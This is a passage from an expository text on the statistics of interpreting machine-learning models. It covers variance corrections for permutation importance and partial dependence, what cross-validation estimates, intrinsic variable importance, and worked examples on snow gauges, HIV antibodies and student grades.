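Molnar and colleagues worked out when the bias disappears. Partial dependence is an average of predictions, so if a learner's predictions are right on average over training sets, its partial dependence is too. Permutation importance needs more. With squared error and conditional sampling it reduces to

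$$\mathrm{PFI}_j(\hat f) = 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}\big(f_0(X), \hat f(X) \mid X_{-j}\big)\big]$$

This is linear in $\hat f$, so errors that cancel across training sets also cancel in the importance. Under marginal sampling with dependent features, a term with the square of $\hat f$ remains, so variation between models alone can shift the average. In either case the condition is hard to check on real data, and some learners violate it by design. The lasso, for example, adds some bias to reduce variance.

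### Refits that share data

Few analysts can collect 15 fresh datasets, so they usually make training sets from a single dataset by bootstrapping or subsampling (drawing a random part without replacement) and test on the remaining cases. The refitted models resemble each other because their training sets share cases, so the spread between them understates how much the result would change with a new dataset.

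The size of the problem follows from a short calculation. Let each refit's estimate have variance $\sigma^2$, and let any two estimates have correlation $\rho$. Their average has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac1m + \frac{m-1}{m}\,\rho\right)$$

The sample variance $S^2$ of the $m$ estimates has expected value $\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, since it measures only the differences between refits. To get the variance of the average from $S^2$ we therefore have to multiply by

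$$\frac1m + \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

The usual formula, $S^2/m$, leaves out the second term. One dataset does not reveal $\rho$, but in 2003 Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio, who were studying estimates of prediction error, suggested setting it to the share of cases in the test set. With $n_1$ training cases and $n_2$ test cases, $\rho = n_2/(n_1+n_2)$, and the estimated variance becomes

$$\left(\frac1m + \frac{n_2}{n_1}\right) S^2$$

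Molnar and colleagues adopted this correction for both measures. With 15 subsamples, each with 63.2% of the data, it raises the multiplier from 0.067 to 0.65 and makes the intervals about three times as wide. The multiplier stays above 0.58 however many times the model is refitted, because refitting on the same cases does not provide the information that new cases would.

They tested the correction on two artificial processes. One was linear, $Y = X_1 - X_2 + \varepsilon$. The other was curved:

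$$Y = X_1 - \sqrt{1-X_2} + X_3X_4 + (X_4/10)^2 + \varepsilon$$

The features were uniform between 0 and 1, and the noise had variance one. Molnar and colleagues refitted a linear model, a regression tree and a random forest 15 times each per dataset. Over 10,000 repetitions, they counted how often the 95% intervals contained the learner's average, which they calculated from separate runs. The table shows the results for bootstrapped datasets of 1,000 cases next to those for refits on fresh data.

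| Learner and process | Partial dependence: uncorrected | Corrected | Fresh data | Importance: uncorrected | Corrected | Fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, linear process | 0.41 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Regression tree, linear process | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Random forest, linear process | 0.38 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Linear model, curved process | 0.41 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.95 |

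The correction helps a great deal, but 95% confidence intervals for feature importance in a linear model still miss the true value one time in three.

These numbers measure how often the intervals contain the average of all the linear models that the learner would fit, and an interval can contain that average and still be wrong about the process. In the last row, the process is curved and no linear model can match it, yet the coverage is almost the same as in the first row.

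### Why the correction falls short

O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, explain when the correction works. Every case affects the result through its own evaluation when it is in a test set and through the models it helps to fit when it is in a training set. Their formulas imply that, in large samples, the correlation between the results of two random splits equals the test share, the value Nadeau and Bengio chose, if all the variation comes from evaluation, and the training share if it all comes from training. Their theory is about measures of predictive performance that average over held-out cases, but it should also apply to partial dependence and permutation importance, which are averages of the same kind.

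It fits the simulation well. For the linear model in the first row, the uncorrected intervals with subsampling had coverage of 0.33 for partial dependence and 0.21 for importance, so the correlations between refits must have been roughly 0.6 and 0.8. The correction sets both to 0.37. Because the outcome was so noisy, most of the variation in partial dependence came from the fitted coefficients, and its correlation of 0.6 is close to the share of the data used for training. The correlation is higher for importance because a case can push importance in the same direction from either the training set or the test set. If the noise in a case lines up with the feature, the case makes the coefficient steeper when it is in the training set, and shuffling the feature increases the error more when it is in the test set.

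In a second simulation by Molnar and colleagues, the noise was a fifth as large as the signal, so most of the variation came from the test cases. The corrected intervals for partial dependence had coverage of 0.95 to 0.97. Intervals from the linear model's own standard errors had coverage of about 0.35, because they include uncertainty from the coefficients but not from the test sample.

More refits can worsen coverage, because as $m$ grows, $1/m$ shrinks and the interval depends more on the term that is too small. Molnar and colleagues saw coverage fall as they went from 2 to 30 refits, and they recommend about 15. Burk and colleagues also cite newer advice to use 25 subsamples, each with 90% of the cases. O'Connell and Speiser's result is a reason for caution about using that advice for importance. At 90%, the correction sets the correlation to 0.1, but a quantity that varies mainly with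 the training data would have a correlation near 0.9.

A better estimate of the variance would not solve every problem. *Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests* (2026) studies a different kind of test, for which the same correction is too cautious with few folds and not cautious enough with many. It states that "No variance correction repairs a non-normal limit." The snow learner is an extreme example. The importance of the first station is either 2.00 or 0, so a mean with a symmetric interval is a poor summary, however accurate the standard error.

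### The heart disease example

Molnar and colleagues also applied their method to 918 patient records. They imagine a researcher who wants to predict heart disease and understand what is associated with it. The researcher compares three learners by their Brier score, the mean squared error of predicted probabilities, and picks a random forest, which has the lowest error (0.125, compared with 0.130 for logistic regression and 0.258 for a single tree).

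With conditional sampling, the slope of a segment of the electrocardiogram and the type of chest pain were the two most important features both in one fitted forest and in the average over 15 refits. The next two were cholesterol and the resting electrocardiogram in the single forest, but sex and another electrocardiogram measure in the average over refits. Only the top two features had intervals that excluded zero.

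However, the single forest's intervals excluded zero for the same two features. A researcher who calculated standard errors without refitting the model would have picked out the same features and had no reason to trust the rest of the ranking. Refitting changed the partial dependence on age more. Predicted risk rose steeply at around 55 in both the single forest's curve and the average curve, but the average had a wider band. A bump near 50 in the single forest's curve was smoother in the average, so it was probably partly due to chance in the fit.

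### Training again without the feature

Permutation importance can describe a fitted model or, after averaging, a learner. Leave-one-covariate-out importance involves the learner from the start, because the analyst has to train a second model:

$$\mathrm{LOCO}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[L\big(Y, \hat f_{-j}(X_{-j})\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L\big(Y, \hat f(X)\big)\big]$$

Here $\hat f_{-j}$ is the model the learner returns when feature $j$ is missing from the training data. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici call measures of this kind "algorithm reliance". The method comes from *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016). The analyst splits the data in two, fits a model to the first part, then deletes the feature's column and refits the model to the same part. For each case in the second part, the analyst then measures how much the prediction error rises without the feature.

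The second model may differ from the first in more than the missing feature. *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference* (2016) points out that a learner that selects features may select quite different ones when one of them is unavailable. In the snow gauge example, the fitted model, $0.9\,x_2$, has a loss of 0.44. Without the first station, the learner returns the same model, so that station has importance zero. Without the second station, the learner has to use the first, and the loss falls to 0.25. The second station therefore has an importance of −0.19, although its permutation importance in the fitted model is 1.62.

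Both numbers are right. Shuffling the second station's readings would make this model's forecasts much worse, but a new model would forecast better if it were trained without them. Averaged over samples, the values are 0.13 for the first station and −0.06 for the second. The negative value reflects a weakness of the learning algorithm, which sometimes relies on the worse station when both are available.

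The formula still does not show which target the analyst has in mind. It can describe the two models fitted to one training set, as *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting* defines it, or the learning algorithm's average over training sets. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) replaces both fitted models with the true regression functions, which makes the quantity a property of the population.

The learner's version seems the most useful of these for a company choosing which data to keep buying, since the company will train again after dropping a source. But it takes a lot of computation, because with 15 training sets and 20 features the analyst has to fit 315 models. Burk and colleagues offer the corrected interval for this measure in their software, but note that its performance has not been studied specifically for this purpose.

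### What cross-validation estimates

Many people who believe they are evaluating a fitted model are estimating a property of the learning algorithm. In cross-validation, the analyst divides the data into, say, ten parts, trains a model on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until every part has served as test data. The analyst then reports the average error of these ten models as the error of a final model trained on all the data.

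Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, distinguish the error of the model at hand from the average error of models that the same procedure would fit to other training sets. They suggest that someone deploying a model cares most about the first, and a researcher comparing algorithms may care about the second. They prove that cross-validation estimates the second better for ordinary least squares, the standard method of fitting a linear model, when the linear model is true and has normal noise. This is surprising because cross-validation uses the data that produced the model at hand.

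The proof uses the textbook fact that, in this setting, the fitted coefficients are independent of the residuals (the differences between the recorded outcomes and the fitted values) when the features are held fixed. The fitted model's true error then depends only on the coefficients, and the cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals, so the estimate is independent of the error it is supposed to measure. Cross-validation on a different set of outcomes, recorded for cases with the same features, would estimate your model's error equally well.

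If the number of features grows in proportion to the number of cases, the correlation between the cross-validation estimate and the fitted model's true error goes to zero, and cross-validation estimates the learning algorithm's average error across training sets more accurately than the fitted model's error. With few features and many cases, the two errors are nearly equal, so the distinction matters little.

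The theorem is about prediction error, so it applies to feature importance only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close, because an importance score averaged over ten folds also comes from ten models, none of which is the final model. An analyst who wants to describe the final model should calculate that model's feature importances on separate test data.

Cross-validation also has the problem of shared data. In an example by Bates and colleagues, with 90 cases and 1,000 features, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. They propose a nested form of cross-validation, which repeats the procedure inside each training set to measure the missing variance. It gives intervals for the error of the fitted model because they found a workable formula for that case. Molnar and colleagues think the idea is promising for importance too, but estimate that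 it could increase computation by up to a thousandfold.

How much variance a formula misses by treating the model as fixed depends on the measure. O'Connell and Speiser show that the contribution of refitting becomes negligible in large samples if the reported measure is a smooth loss that the learner minimises. In a simulation that did not meet this condition, refitting accounted for 45% of the main part of the variance of the Brier score. Learners rarely minimise importance, so the large-sample result is unlikely to apply to it.

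There is also a limit to what any resampling method can establish about a learner. Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, ask how well we can judge a learner without assumptions about it or the data. Judging one fitted model is easy with enough held-out cases, but judging the learner is fundamentally hard unless the data are many times larger than the training sets in question. Assuming that the learner is stable, so that small changes in the data change the model only slightly, does not help until the stability is so strong that the fitted models are essentially not random. Cross-validation may give a good estimate of the learner's average behaviour, but a guarantee needs either assumptions or much more data.

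### More of the pipeline

If an interpretation describes the whole learning procedure, every step that could have turned out differently adds to its uncertainty. One such step is filling in missing values. Analysts commonly impute each missing value once, for example with the column's mean, and then treat the completed table as if every value had been observed. Golchian and Wright studied how this affects intervals for permutation importance, partial dependence and Shapley values.

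The alternative is multiple imputation, which creates $M$ completed tables with different plausible values. The analyst refits the learner on resampled versions of each table and pools the results. If $W$ is the average variance within a table and $B$ the variance between tables, the total variance is

$$W + \left(1 + \frac1M\right) B$$

Single imputation sets $B$ to zero. Golchian and Wright simulated datasets of 1,000 cases with correlated features, removed between 10% and 40% of the values, and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. Single imputation understated the variance, and in most settings only multiple imputation came close to the intended coverage. With mean imputation, the intervals for permutation importance became narrower as more data went missing.

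They then removed 40% of the values from a dataset of 1,599 red wines. Mean imputation raised the squared error of the quality predictions from 0.41 to 0.48, and multiple imputation raised it to 0.42. Mean imputation damaged the interpretation more than the predictions, drastically understating the importance of alcohol, the most important feature in the complete data. Multiple imputation is laborious because 40 tables with 15 refits each require 600 models.

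For some learners, theory can replace the refits. *Boulevard* (2018) introduced a form of boosting, which builds a model from many small trees, each correcting the ones before. The paper also introduced the reproduction interval, a range for the prediction that the same learner would make after training on another independent sample. If predictions at a point $x$ are normally distributed across samples with variance $\sigma_x^2$, the difference between two independent predictions is normal with mean zero and variance $2\sigma_x^2$.

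A confidence interval for the average prediction extends $1.96\,\sigma_x$ on either side of the present model's prediction. A reproduction interval, which is meant to contain the next model's prediction, is wider by a factor of $\sqrt2$ because both models vary. Any bias of the learner is the same in both models and cancels in the difference between their predictions, so the reproduction interval is valid for retraining even if the learner is systematically wrong about the world.

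Fang and colleagues extended this to explainable boosting machines, whose prediction is a sum of curves, one for each feature. People read these curves as the explanation, so a band around a curve shows how far the explanation can be trusted. Fang and colleagues average the trees, which ordinary boosting adds up, and prove that each curve then approaches a weighted sum of the training outcomes. They can calculate its standard error from the weights, without refitting. In simulations with 5 to 20 features, their 95% intervals contained the true function about 95% of the time, while intervals from bootstrapping an ordinary explainable boosting machine contained it only 29% to 51% of the time. The reproduction intervals were somewhat too wide.

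The comparison is less one-sided than it looks from coverage alone. It used only ten repetitions, and the ordinary machines predicted more accurately, with typical errors of 0.51 to 0.58, compared with 0.66 to 1.00 for the modified ones. The new intervals also describe the uncertainty of the modified learner, not that of the ordinary machine, which someone might still be using. *Statistical Inference for Gradient Boosting Regression* (2025) describes how to turn such intervals into tests, including a test of whether the learner's average prediction equals a given value.

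### The objection that nobody deploys the average

An obvious objection to this averaging is that it describes a model nobody uses. No snow model has importances of 1.40 and 0.49. The refits also differ from the final model, since each was trained on only part of the data.

The complaint is justified if one model will make decisions for years, because an explanation of those decisions has to come from that model. But if a company retrains every month, next month's model does not exist yet, and the best available guide to it is how the learning algorithm has behaved across refits. Even then, the average alone is a poor guide if the refits fall into distinct groups. It would be more useful to report that about 70% of them rely on the first station and 30% on the second. Fifteen refits are enough to notice such a split, though not to measure it precisely. Even fifteen may be impractical for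 a large neural network, where another run with a new random seed can take as much computation as the first.

Another reply is to deploy the average. An ensemble predicts with the mean of its members' predictions, and it is a real model with importances of its own. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) compares these with the average importance of the members, using leave-one-covariate-out importance. Apart from sampling error, the distance between the ensemble's importance and the true value is the members' average distance multiplied by

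$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{B}$$

where $B$ is now the number of members and $\rho$ the correlation between their outputs. With 15 members and a correlation of 0.5, the error falls by almost half. A large ensemble of snow models has values of about 0.17 and −0.02 for the two stations. The members' averages are 0.13 and −0.06, and the optimal predictor has 0.19 and 0.

The gain does not extend to every measure. With marginal permutation importance, the same ensemble gives the first station 1.06, which is further from the optimal predictor's 2.00 than the members' average of 1.40. If each of the thirty hospitals is going to train and use a single model, the relevant quantity is still the average over refits, together with its spread, because an ensemble's importances don't show what to expect from a single model.

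## The view that an interpretation describes the data generating process

A scientist who fits a model to learn about a disease, a genome or a school system often has no use for the model after the study. Tang and Westling (2023), in *Nonparametric Assessment of Variable Selection and Ranking Algorithms*, mention that a small subset of genes often regulates a cell's function, and biologists want to identify those genes. A random forest's heavy reliance on one gene matters to them only if that gene carries information about the cell. Averaging over refits does not reliably show which genes do, since a learner can miss the same pattern in every sample.

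*Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, König and colleagues, 2022) cites studies that used interpretation methods to find out what predicts crop yields, personality traits and seasonal rainfall. Researchers know that such an analysis describes a model, but they often imply that the findings also hold for the world. Freiesleben and colleagues think many disputes about interpretation methods come from confusing the aim of understanding the model with the aim of learning about the world. An auditor may want to know how a model behaves on cases that never occur, while a scientist cares about a property of the model only if it corresponds to something in the phenomenon.

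Statisticians have made that correspondence exact in two ways. One defines the quantity of interest for the population, without mentioning a model, and uses models only to estimate it. The other starts from a trained model and works out which facts about the population the model approximates.

### Importance as lost predictability

A feature with great predictive value can look unimportant just because the model at hand makes little use of it. Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2021), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, therefore compare the best possible predictions with and without the feature. Let $f_{0,-j}$ be the function with the lowest expected loss among all functions that ignore feature $j$. The feature's intrinsic importance is

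$$\psi_j = \mathbb{E}\big[L\big(Y, f_{0,-j}(X_{-j})\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L\big(Y, f_0(X)\big)\big]$$

Both terms depend only on the population and the loss. The difference cannot be negative, because the functions of all the features include every function that leaves one out.

For the snow gauges, the lowest attainable squared error is 0.25 with both stations, 0.44 without the first and 0.25 without the second. The intrinsic importance is therefore 0.19 for the first station and 0 for the second. The conditional permutation importance of the optimal predictor was 0.38 for the first station, which is twice its intrinsic importance. For squared error this factor is always two, because replacing a value with a random draw adds an error as large as the one caused by losing the information.

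The definition also works for groups of features. Without both stations, the error rises to 1.25, so the pair has an importance of 1.00, more than five times that of the first station alone. If the second station were an exact copy of the first, each would have an importance of zero, but the pair would still have an importance of 1.00. A feature with an importance of zero is therefore dispensable when all the others are available, but it may still be related to the outcome.

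Intrinsic importance also depends on how the features vary together. If the correlation between the stations were 0.5 instead of 0.9, the first station's importance would be 0.75, although the river would follow it exactly as before. (What would happen to the river if someone changed the snow is a causal question, which intrinsic importance does not answer.)

Williamson and colleagues allow other measures of predictive success, such as the share of variance explained, the share of correct classifications, or the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. For example, dividing 0.19 by the variance of the river's flow shows that the first station adds 15 percentage points to the share of variance explained.

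The term "model-agnostic" has two meanings. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) uses it for measures of how features contribute to the observed outcome, as opposed to measures of a particular trained model. Ewald and colleagues, like many others, use it for methods that work on any trained model. Permutation importance is model-agnostic in their sense even when it describes only one fitted model.

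Since the definition of intrinsic importance involves no algorithm, it can be used to evaluate algorithms. Tang and Westling use it to compare methods that select or rank features. For each method, they estimate the intrinsic importance of the top feature, then of the top two together, the top three, and so on. A good ranking reaches a high value with few features.

### Estimating it with machine learning

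The optimal predictors are unknown, so the analyst trains one model with all the features and another without feature $j$, and subtracts their losses on held-out cases. Leave-one-covariate-out importance uses the same calculation. An analyst studying the learner wants its weaknesses to show up in the result, but one studying the population wants to remove them and so uses the best learner available. Williamson and colleagues recommend flexible learners, and in their main application they used the Super Learner, which averages many learners with weights chosen by cross-validation.

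Flexible learners approach the optimal predictor slowly as data accumulate, and quantities calculated from them often inherit a bias that makes confidence intervals invalid. Statisticians usually have to correct for this. Williamson and colleagues prove that the simple difference in losses needs no correction for a large class of measures. With squared error, the reason is the identity

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - \hat f(X))^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - f_0(X))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(X) - f_0(X))^2\big]$$

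The left side is the fitted model's excess loss, and the right side is its squared distance from the optimal predictor. A model whose predictions are typically 0.1 away from the optimal ones therefore has an excess loss of only 0.01. Similarly, a small step away from the minimum of any smooth function hardly changes its value.

The sampling error of an average shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$. For the excess loss to become negligible in comparison, the squared distance between the model and the optimum has to shrink faster than $n^{-1/2}$, so the distance itself has to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$. With 10,000 cases, $n^{-1/2}$ is 0.01 and $n^{-1/4}$ is 0.1. This requirement is fairly mild, since a correctly specified linear model approaches the optimum much faster, at the rate $n^{-1/2}$. But nobody can check it directly on the data at hand, because the optimal function is unknown, and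 it becomes doubtful with many features and few cases.

Both models have to meet the condition because the importance is the difference between their losses. Excess loss in the model without the feature makes the feature look more important than it is, and excess loss in the full model makes it look less important. For the snow model $0.9\,x_2$, the first station's leave-one-covariate-out importance was zero because the full model's excess loss of 0.19 cancelled the station's true importance of 0.19. When both fits are good enough, importance in the fitted models approaches intrinsic importance. *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance* (Zhao and Williamson, 2026) proves this for one resampling method.

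Training a second large neural network for every feature takes a lot of computation. In *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification*, Singh, Pennella and colleagues (2026) instead obtain the reduced model by making a small adjustment to the full network, which they calculate with a penalised logistic regression. They prove that, under their assumptions, the error shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$. An earlier proof had shown only that it shrinks at that rate, which is not enough for the theory of Williamson and colleagues.

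The analyst also has to evaluate each model on cases outside its training set. Cross-fitting does this by rotating the training and test parts for both models, as in cross-validation. Williamson and colleagues tested it on simulated data with a yes-or-no outcome, using 1,000 datasets of each size up to 4,000 cases. With cross-fitting, the coverage of their 95% intervals approached 95% as the datasets grew, whichever learner they used. Without it, the intervals from random forests and the Super Learner missed the true importance too often. Adding many irrelevant features also reduced coverage in small samples, but this effect shrank with more data.

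### Testing whether a feature adds anything

The usual interval fails when the true importance is zero, which is the case a scientist may want to test. For the second snow station, the best predictor is the same function, $x_1$, with or without the station. The two losses are equal in every case, so their difference has no sampling variation from which to calculate a standard error. In practice, the estimated difference reflects only the estimation error of the two fitted models, which generally isn't normally distributed, so a test can't assume that it is.

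Williamson and colleagues solve this by sample splitting. They estimate the loss of the full model on one half of the data and the loss of the reduced model on the other half. The two estimates are then independent, so their difference has an ordinary standard error and the test is valid even if the importance is zero. Cross-fitting, which makes flexible learners safe to use, can still take place within each half.

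Splitting the data makes the estimate much less precise. Suppose we have 1,000 days of snow data and already know the optimal predictors. The standard error for the first station's importance is about 0.016 if both losses come from the same cases and 0.032 if they come from separate halves. The difference hardly matters when the true importance is 0.19. But if the stations had a correlation of 0.99, the first station's importance would be only 0.02. The standard error without splitting would also be smaller, so the importance would be more than four standard errors from zero without splitting, but less than one with it.

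With enough data, even a trivial importance becomes statistically significant. Williamson and colleagues therefore also describe a test of whether the importance exceeds a threshold the scientist considers meaningful.

### An application to HIV

Williamson and colleagues applied the method to VRC01, an antibody that neutralises many variants of HIV-1. Two randomised trials had tested whether it prevents infection, and the researchers also planned to study how its protection depends on the virus's amino acids. There were thousands of amino-acid features, so they first needed a shorter list. Williamson and colleagues used laboratory data on 611 viruses to identify which groups of features best predict whether the antibody neutralises a virus.

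The same five of thirteen groups were the most important whether importance was measured by classification accuracy or by how well positive cases were ranked above negative ones. The sites where the virus binds to CD4, a receptor on human immune cells, had the smallest p-value, about $7 \times 10^{-9}$. This result agrees with earlier experiments in which changes at those sites altered the virus's sensitivity to the antibody.

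The analysis compared each group with a baseline that contained only the geographic region of the infected person. It therefore shows that a group is informative, but not that the group adds anything to the others. One of the top five groups consists of sites that vary together with the places where the antibody attaches, and it may rank that high only because of this correlation. The analysis could instead have tested what each group adds to all the others, but groups with overlapping information might then all have looked unnecessary.

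The data also contained about 800 individual features. Testing each at the 5% level would produce about 40 false positives if none of the features were important. Burk and colleagues say that exploratory work often only needs to limit the expected share of false positives among the findings, while a confirmatory study should limit the chance of getting any false positives at all.

### What a trained model represents

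Many scientists already have a trained model and would like to learn from it directly. With a traditional model, they can often do this by reading its parameters. For example, a Newtonian model of the Earth and the Moon contains two masses and the gravitational constant, and each stands for something in the world.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the individual weights of a neural network do not represent anything in the world. Whether a weight raises or lowers the prediction depends on all the other weights, and ordinary training does not tie it to a real quantity. Some training techniques even make a network less likely to store a piece of information in one place. Researchers have found units that respond to recognisable concepts, but a single unit may respond to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

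The function as a whole does represent something, because training brings it closer to the optimal predictor, which is a fact about the population. Which fact it is depends on the loss:

| Loss that the learner minimises | Optimal predictor | For a student's result in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Mean of $Y$ given the features | Average grade of students with these features |
| Absolute error | Median of $Y$ given the features | Grade that half of such students exceed |
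| Share of wrong classifications | Most probable class | "Pass" if most such students pass |
| Cross-entropy (a penalty for giving the actual result a low probability) | Probability of every class | Share of such students who pass |

A scientist can only use a model to answer questions that could be answered with the optimal predictor for the chosen loss. Ewald and colleagues give an example in which one feature affects the spread of the outcome but not its mean. The best model for squared error doesn't use that feature, so shuffling the feature's values doesn't change the predictions, and its permutation importance is zero even though the outcome depends on it.

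Freiesleben and colleagues turn this into a procedure with four steps. The scientist first states the question as an estimand. Second, the scientist shows that the optimal predictor, together with some knowledge of how the features are distributed, would be enough to calculate the estimand. This step rules out questions that even a perfect model could not answer. Third, the scientist does the calculation with the trained model and real data, and finally works out how large the error could be.

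### Language grades and mathematics grades

Their example uses the records of Portuguese students, with grades in Portuguese and mathematics from 0 to 20 and 30 other features, such as age and parents' education. An educator wants to know how mathematics grades are related to language grades. In a linear regression on the Portuguese grade alone, each additional point in Portuguese is associated with 0.77 more points in mathematics on average (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.91). The regression has a mean squared error of 16.0 on test data, compared with 8.9 for a neural network that uses all the features.

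That comparison may make the straight line look worse than it is. A linear regression with several features has an error of 12.4, so much of the network's advantage comes from having more features and not from its flexibility. The errors also don't show that a straight line describes the relationship between the two grades poorly, because even the best possible curve based on the Portuguese grade alone might have an error close to 16.

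The educator's estimand is the average mathematics grade $Y$ among students with a given Portuguese grade $X_p$. The network approximates the average given *all* the features, so the scientist has to average its predictions over the other features:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_p = x] = \mathbb{E}\big[f_0(X) \mid X_p = x\big]$$

This is partial dependence with conditional sampling. The equation holds because averaging in two stages gives the same result as averaging all at once. Freiesleben and colleagues also require the calculation to be continuous, so that a model close to the optimal predictor gives an answer close to the right one.

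In the snow gauge example, the optimal predictor, $x_1$, does not use the second station. Its conditional partial dependence on that station still has a slope of 0.9, which is correct, since one more unit of snow there goes with 0.9 more units of flow on average. The fitted model, $0.9\,x_2$, leaves out the better station, but its slopes for the two stations, 0.81 and 0.9, are close to the true values of 1 and 0.9.

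The scientist averages the network's predicted mathematics grades for students with each Portuguese grade. Very few students had a grade below 8, so Freiesleben and colleagues added six copies of the dataset in which they moved every Portuguese grade up or down by one, two or three points. They justified this by saying that grades are noisy. In the resulting curve, the mathematics grade depends on the Portuguese grade only between about 8 and 17.

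The last step is to assess how far to trust the curve. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish model error, which comes from using the network instead of the optimal predictor, from estimation error, which comes from averaging over a limited number of students. They estimated both with bootstrap samples and found that most of the uncertainty was model error. The intervals were narrow for Portuguese grades between about 8 and 17 and wide outside that range, so the flat ends of the curve may be due to a lack of data. The regression's narrow interval of 0.63 to 0.91 doesn't show where the estimate is less certain, because the regression assumes the same slope for all grades.

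The network's intervals also rest on the assumption that the estimates are right on average. Refitting cannot check this, and a learner that balances bias and variance well for its predictions overall may balance them poorly for this curve. Freiesleben and colleagues mention methods that correct for this, and admit that their bootstrap may understate the variance.

The educator could answer this question without the network, by averaging the mathematics grades of students with each Portuguese grade, perhaps with some smoothing. Freiesleben and colleagues concede that they have not shown their approach to be the best, and they cite early comparisons in which estimating a quantity directly seemed better for standard tasks such as feature importance. They think their approach is useful when a scientist has built a model for prediction and wants further insights with little extra work, or has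 access to a powerful model but not to the data and computers used to train it.

A trained model is more helpful when the question involves many features at once. Freiesleben and colleagues used conditional permutation importance to test whether a student's Portuguese grade carries information about performance in mathematics that study time, absences, parents' education and the other features do not. The 90% interval excluded zero, so they concluded that it does. With images or sound, such questions are often hard to state, because scientists think in terms of objects or words, while the features are pixels or frequencies.

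### Which measure reveals which dependence

Two people who want to learn about the data generating process can need different importance measures. Ewald and colleagues imagine a doctor with measurements of several biomarkers. The doctor may want to know which markers are associated with the disease, whether a certain marker is still needed once all the others are available, or whether a particular set of other markers could replace it. The doctor can answer at most one of these questions with a single importance score.

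They worked out what a non-zero value of each measure proves. Their guide also covers leave-one-covariate-in importance and SAGE values. Leave-one-covariate-in importance is the fall in loss when a model that uses only one feature replaces a constant prediction. SAGE values are Shapley values that divide up the model's predictive success instead of a single prediction.

| If this is not zero | then the outcome depends on the feature | provided that |
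|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-covariate-in importance | by itself | the models are optimal |
| Permutation importance, marginal sampling | by itself | the feature is independent of the others among cases with the same outcome |
| Permutation importance, conditional sampling | given all other features | (no condition on the model) |
| Leave-one-covariate-out importance | given all other features | the models are optimal |
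| Rise in loss when a model uses a set $G$ without the feature, compared with $G$ plus the feature | given $G$ | the models are optimal |
| SAGE value, conditional sampling | given at least one set of other features | the model is optimal |

"Optimal" here means optimal for squared error or cross-entropy. The table is about the exact quantities, so an estimate of one still needs a confidence interval or a test.

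Marginal permutation importance is a poor guide to the data. Suppose $X_1$ is unrelated to the outcome, $X_2$ is an exact copy of $X_1$, and the model predicts $x_1 - x_2$, which is always zero on real cases. When $Y$ and $X_1$ both have variance one, shuffling $X_1$ raises the squared error from 1 to 3, so this unrelated feature gets an importance of 2. Training can produce such a model. Ewald and colleagues trained a linear model with interactions on simulated data, and it contained the term $0.36\,x_1 - 0.36\,x_2$ for two nearly identical features that were independent of the outcome. The model explained more than 99% of the variance, but permutation importance still rated both features as relevant.

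Even with independent features, a non-zero value does not show that a feature is informative by itself. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two fair coin tosses, and let $Y$ be 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. Neither coin alone gives any information about $Y$, but together they determine it. Shuffling either coin reduces a perfect model's accuracy to chance.

Conditional permutation importance is the most attractive entry in the table because a non-zero value shows that the outcome depends on the feature given the others, even if the model is poor. A value of zero may only mean that the model does not use the feature, as is the case for the first snow station in the model at hand. The scientist can conclude from a zero that the outcome is independent of the feature given the others only if the model is optimal for cross-entropy. The draws also have to follow the true conditional distribution, which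 the scientist has to estimate. Burk and colleagues offer several ways to do so. The simplest and fastest assumes that the features are jointly normal, and the more flexible ones take more computation.

Ewald and colleagues return to the bicycle rentals, for which permutation importance and leave-one-covariate-out importance ranked the features differently. They conclude from the leave-one-covariate-out results that at least weather, season, temperature, month, wind speed and weekday are associated with rentals given the other features. The top features by permutation importance may only share information with other features. According to their own table, the conclusion from leave-one-covariate-out importance requires optimal models, but they used a random forest with default settings. It explained 90% of the variance in test data, which is good but hardly shows that no better model exists.

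They have doubts about this requirement themselves. Nobody can be certain of having an optimal model, and pursuing the last small gains in accuracy leads to enormous combinations of models with almost unlimited interactions between features. They worry about how this affects the interpretation and want more research on it. They also point out that a statistical test of independence could answer all three of the doctor's questions without a predictive model. They consider some of the model-based measures needlessly complicated for the question of whether one marker is associated with the disease, since it involves only two variables.

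### Leaving out the fitted model

Parr, Wilson and Hamrick (2020), in *Nonparametric Feature Impact and Importance*, go further and propose leaving out the fitted model. They trained four models on a dataset of Boston house prices and ranked the features with SHAP. A random forest and a set of boosted trees put the same two features first but gave them quite different weights, and a support vector machine reversed their order. Each of these three models explained more than 85% of the variance in held-out data. They conclude that a feature's effect on the outcome exists in the data with or without a model, so we should calculate it from the data. They call this effect "impact", and reserve "importance" for a feature's usefulness in prediction.

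They define impact by supposing that a smooth function $f$ generated the outcome exactly, $y = f(x)$. Starting from the feature's lowest value, they add up the changes in $y$ as the feature increases and the others stay constant:

$$\mathrm{PD}_j(z) = \int_{a_j}^{z} f_j'(t)\, dt$$

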